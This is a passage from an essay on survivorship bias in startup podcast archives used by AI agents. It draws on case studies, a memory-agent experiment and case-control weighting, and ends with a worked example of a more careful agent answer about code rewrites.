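One guest, Gina Gotthilf, who led growth at Duolingo, noticed the problem. She described delaying a test of badges for six months, running a poor version of it, and then dropping the idea for about eight more months. Badges later improved almost every measure the company tracked. Gotthilf compared this story to telling a job interviewer that your biggest weakness is perfectionism, and then listed several projects that had simply failed.

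A founder could still use parts of the episode. Conrad recalls that three online pet shops each raised more than $50 million and spent it on television advertising in a race that none of them could win. A founder with two well-funded rivals can check whether the same thing is happening in their market. But seven speakers chosen this way can't show how often companies fail or which practices make failure more likely.

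### How one project became a rule

Crowley declined to name the company but said its team had decided to rewrite an old, central part of its product. An engineer expected the rewrite to take six months, but it was still unfinished after two and a half years. Crowley blamed arrogance and a failure to research what the new version had to do, then gave general advice: "If anyone ever tells you to do a rewrite, don't do it." Rachitsky agreed, having seen redesigns go wrong.

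The Lenny RAG server's extracted file, which Glama reproduces, contains a stronger lesson, that full product rewrites are "almost universally disasters". Crowley drew a general rule from one project, and the extraction software turned it into a claim about how often rewrites fail, which neither speaker had made.

The file also describes the rewrite as never having shipped, which Crowley didn't say, and identifies the company as Toast, which is a guess based on where Crowley works now. An agent that quoted the file accurately would repeat these errors.

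The rule may also be out of date. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the agents ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand. The team knows of 19 things that the port broke and has fixed them all. In July Willison (2026) found traces of the Rust version in the released copy of Claude Code, which suggested that this version was already running on millions of devices.

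Sumner had shared Crowley's view, writing that "historically, rewrites are a terrible idea". The rewrite's success refutes the rule against all rewrites, but Sumner's article is also a testimonial. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the AI model, and the article can't show how many other AI-assisted rewrites went wrong.

The details of the two cases are more informative than either moral. Bun had a test suite of over a million checks that worked on both versions, and the agents copied the old program's behavior instead of redesigning it. Crowley's team hadn't worked out what its new version had to do. Perhaps the risk of a rewrite depends largely on whether a team can check the new version against the old one. Two cases can't establish this, but a founder can look into it. The extracted file doesn't date its lessons. An archive should at least do that, so that an agent can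 tell whether tools have changed since.

### Do agents learn from recorded failures?

Software agents that keep notes on their own work offer a more controlled way to test the effect of including failures. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had an agent carry out tasks on websites. After each attempt, a language model judged whether the agent had succeeded. The agent then saved lessons for later tasks, drawing strategies from its successes and pitfalls to avoid from its failures.

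On a set of shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time without a memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. Most of the improvement therefore came from the lessons from successes. The set had fewer than 190 tasks, so adding lessons from failures helped the agent complete only about six more.

The researchers also added failures to two other memory systems, both designed to reuse successful attempts. One improved from 40.6% to 41.7%, and the other fell from 44.4% to 42.2%. These small differences could be chance, but they give no reason to think that adding failures to a system built for successes will help much. Most interview tools are built for successes. Lenny RAG, for example, looks for actionable insights, and might reduce an interview about a company that closed to another confident rule.

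ReasoningBank's agent made all the attempts itself and could learn from every one, whereas an interview archive contains only the attempts that a host heard about and liked. The judging model was right only 72.7% of the time, but in simulations, raising its accuracy from 70% to 90% made little difference. The result supports using failures as a source of warnings. It doesn't show that an agent could estimate a founder's odds from them, because the memory stores lessons without counting how often each strategy worked.

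*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes a test closer to the founder's problem. Models would forecast clinical trial results after reading nothing, related successes, related failures, both, or both with the causes of failure labeled. The paper predicts that reading only successes will make forecasts worse than reading nothing, and that labeled failures will help most. Nobody has run the experiment yet, but the paper cites work in which adding failed chemical reactions to a model's training data improved its predictions.

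The proposed labels separate failures of method, sound attempts that didn't work, and cases where nobody can tell which. Crowley's rewrite looks like a failure of method, since the team skipped its research, so it is weak evidence about rewrites that are well prepared. Pets.com is harder to label because Conrad blames both the advertising race and the slow internet connections of the time.

Labels like these would be less reliable for companies than for experiments. A scientist can read a trial's plan and judge the method without knowing the result. Few companies leave such a plan, so the halo effect could distort the labels.

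### Drawing the failures at random

To estimate how often a practice works, researchers need an archive whose failures were sampled, not just collected, but they don't need to interview every failed company. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, explain a method that epidemiologists call case-control sampling. A researcher takes all the rare cases, or a random sample of them, adds a random sample of the others, and then corrects for having taken too many of the rare ones.

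Their example is a set of 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, only 1,042 of which were for pairs at war. A researcher who kept all the wars and a small sample of the peaceful pairs could avoid about 99% of the variable cost of collecting data.

The correction gives each case a weight. If τ is the share of successes in the whole population and ȳ is their share in the sample, the weights are

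successes: τ / ȳ

all others: (1 − τ) / (1 − ȳ)

Consider the 2,000 imaginary firms from earlier, of which 110 earned 10. Suppose a podcast interviews all 110, plus one in ten of the other 1,890. A typical sample would look like this:

| | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with firms that earned 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Interviews with other firms | 90 | 99 |
| Success rate in the interviews | 53% | 9% |
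| Success rate after weighting | 10% | 1% |

Successes make up 5.5% of the population but 110 of the 299 interviews, or 36.8%. Each success therefore gets a weight of about 0.15, and every other firm a weight of about 1.5. For bold firms, the weighted success rate is

(100 × 0.15) / (100 × 0.15 + 90 × 1.5) = 15 / 150 = 10%

The same calculation gives 1% for cautious firms. Both rates match the whole population, but they make boldness look ten times better because the podcast has recorded only whether each firm earned 10. Recording what the other firms earned would show that all 90 of the bold ones earned nothing, while 90 of the 99 cautious ones earned 1. After weighting, 90% of bold firms and 9% of cautious firms earned nothing, and the average firm in each group earned 1. An archive that defines success as a billion-dollar valuation and treats every other result alike would mislead in the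 same way, even with perfect sampling.

The number of extra interviews is manageable. King and Zeng suggest starting with as many ordinary cases as rare ones, and seldom going beyond two to five times as many. An archive of 300 successful guests would therefore need about 300 more interviews to start. They also warn that both groups must come from the same population. Comparing liver cancer patients in one hospital with healthy people from the whole country would be misleading, because the patients are also people who sought medical care and got the right tests.

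A podcast could easily make this mistake by comparing famous Californian founders with failed founders from everywhere. Looking for failures in the news wouldn't solve the problem. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* points out that software-written test questions about the companies most in the news rarely cover bankrupt ones. Similarly, a host who relied on the news would find Pets.com and Quibi but miss most of the companies that closed quietly. It would be better to start from a list made before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every company that joined a particular accelerator in 2019.

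Some founders on that list would refuse an interview, and those who failed may refuse more often. The host could fill some gaps with public records, though even a complete sample wouldn't prove that a practice caused success.

### Recording the bet before the result

Founders also need to describe their decisions before they know the outcomes. Registered Reports are a scientific model for this, in which a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone has seen the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Selective publication may not explain the whole gap, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for ideas they have doubts about.

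A host could do something similar by recording 100 founders in the month they make a major decision. Each founder would explain the plan, its odds of success, and the alternatives. The host would promise to publish every recording, with the result, after five years. This would prevent hindsight bias in the accounts and stop the host from dropping the failures. It would also show how much to trust founders' confidence. If 50 founders gave their plans an 80% chance and 20 of those plans succeeded, an agent could report that founders who said 80% succeeded 40% of the time.

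The drawbacks are the delay and the publicity. Five years is a long time in software, and a founder who expects customers and investors to listen may overstate the odds of success. A sealed written estimate would reduce that temptation. For existing interviews, hosts could ask guests for an email or board memo from the time of the decision, and archives could store it with the quotation.

### What to show beside a quotation

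A base rate is more useful when an agent presents it clearly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, cite research in which people and language models neglected base rates less when the numbers appeared as counts. "Of 1,000 bold firms, 100 earned 10 and 900 earned nothing" should therefore work better than "a 10% success rate". King and Zeng recommend reporting both probabilities in a comparison. "Ten times as likely" can describe 10% against 1% or 0.1% against 0.01%, and the difference would matter a great deal to someone about to give up a salary.

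The main difficulty is finding a rate that fits the founder's situation. Perhaps nobody has counted the companies that dropped a second product with four months of cash left. If an agent finds only a closure rate for all startups, it should say which companies the figure covers. Even a well-chosen rate describes an average company, so a founder with a large signed contract may reasonably expect better odds.

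A published account of how the host chose the guests would also help. The page for the failure episode gives part of one. It describes the stories as favorites and discloses that Rachitsky may have invested in the companies discussed. The extracted file has fields for guests' expertise and the lessons of their stories, but none for how they were chosen or for financial interests, so an agent searching it can't pass this information on. A fuller account would state how many people the host considered, how many declined, and whether the result of each decision was known beforehand.

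Disclosing how the examples were chosen probably won't change many decisions by itself, since people in the betting experiment acknowledged the selection and followed the examples anyway. It would be more useful to a researcher trying to correct the sample. If a host interviews every founder whose company passes a stated valuation, the researcher can look for comparable companies that didn't pass it. A rule such as "our favorite stories" is too vague for that.

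### Prompting the model to consider missing cases

The easiest remedy is an instruction to the agent, but tests of such instructions have had mixed results. Huang and colleagues tried debiasing prompts on three models from 2024. The prompts made the models much less likely to favor the first option in a list, improving their score by 40.5 points. But accuracy fell by 4.4 points on Malberg and colleagues' test set for judgment biases.

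More instruction doesn't always reduce bias. In *Behavioral Economics of AI (2026)*, telling models to act as rational investors reduced their biases modestly, but giving them a four-step procedure for rational choice didn't help. Giving them the main findings of a 1979 paper on how people misjudge risk reduced rational answers by about 29%. *Behavioral Economics of AI* attributes this to information overload, though the models may also have imitated the behavior described in the findings. But *The Bias is in the Details* found that more detailed prompts often made models more resistant to bias, though how much depended on the bias and the model.

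Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, recommends asking a model, after it has answered, whether it could be wrong. In Hills' demonstrations, this question led models to mention errors, contrary evidence and alternatives that their first answers had left out. A developer could make an agent ask itself this before it replies. But a model can probably find reasons to doubt a good answer too, so developers would need to check whether its final recommendations improve.

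None of these studies gave a model an archive of testimonials. A prompt for an agent that uses one could ask, "Which companies would have tried this without appearing in the archive, and has anyone counted them?" This is more specific than a warning about bias. It gives the agent something to search for, and the agent can say so if it finds nothing. The earlier test with two invented worlds would show whether the prompt makes agents less confident when they should be.

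### One answer, rewritten

Suppose a founder asks whether to rewrite their product's old code. Working from the extracted lesson, an agent might reply: "Don't do it. Maggie Crowley of Toast learned that full rewrites are almost universally disasters." An agent that had read the transcript and searched outside the archive could write this instead:

> You can't tell from this archive how often rewrites fail. It has one detailed account, from Maggie Crowley, whose team at an unnamed company expected a rewrite to take six months and hadn't finished after two and a half years. Crowley now advises against all rewrites, but also says the team hadn't researched what the new version needed to do. The account is from memory, and nobody else from the project gives their version here. Outside the archive, Sumner reports that AI agents ported more than 500,000 lines of code in 11 days in 2026. Sumner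 works for the company that made the AI, and the project already had over a million automatic checks for the new code to pass. These cases show that a rewrite can go badly or well, but not how likely either is for you. If you have tests that both the old and new versions could run, and you could survive the work taking five times as long as planned, it makes sense to try a small part first. Sumner's agents started with three files out of 1,448. If you don't have the tests, it's better to write them before you decide.
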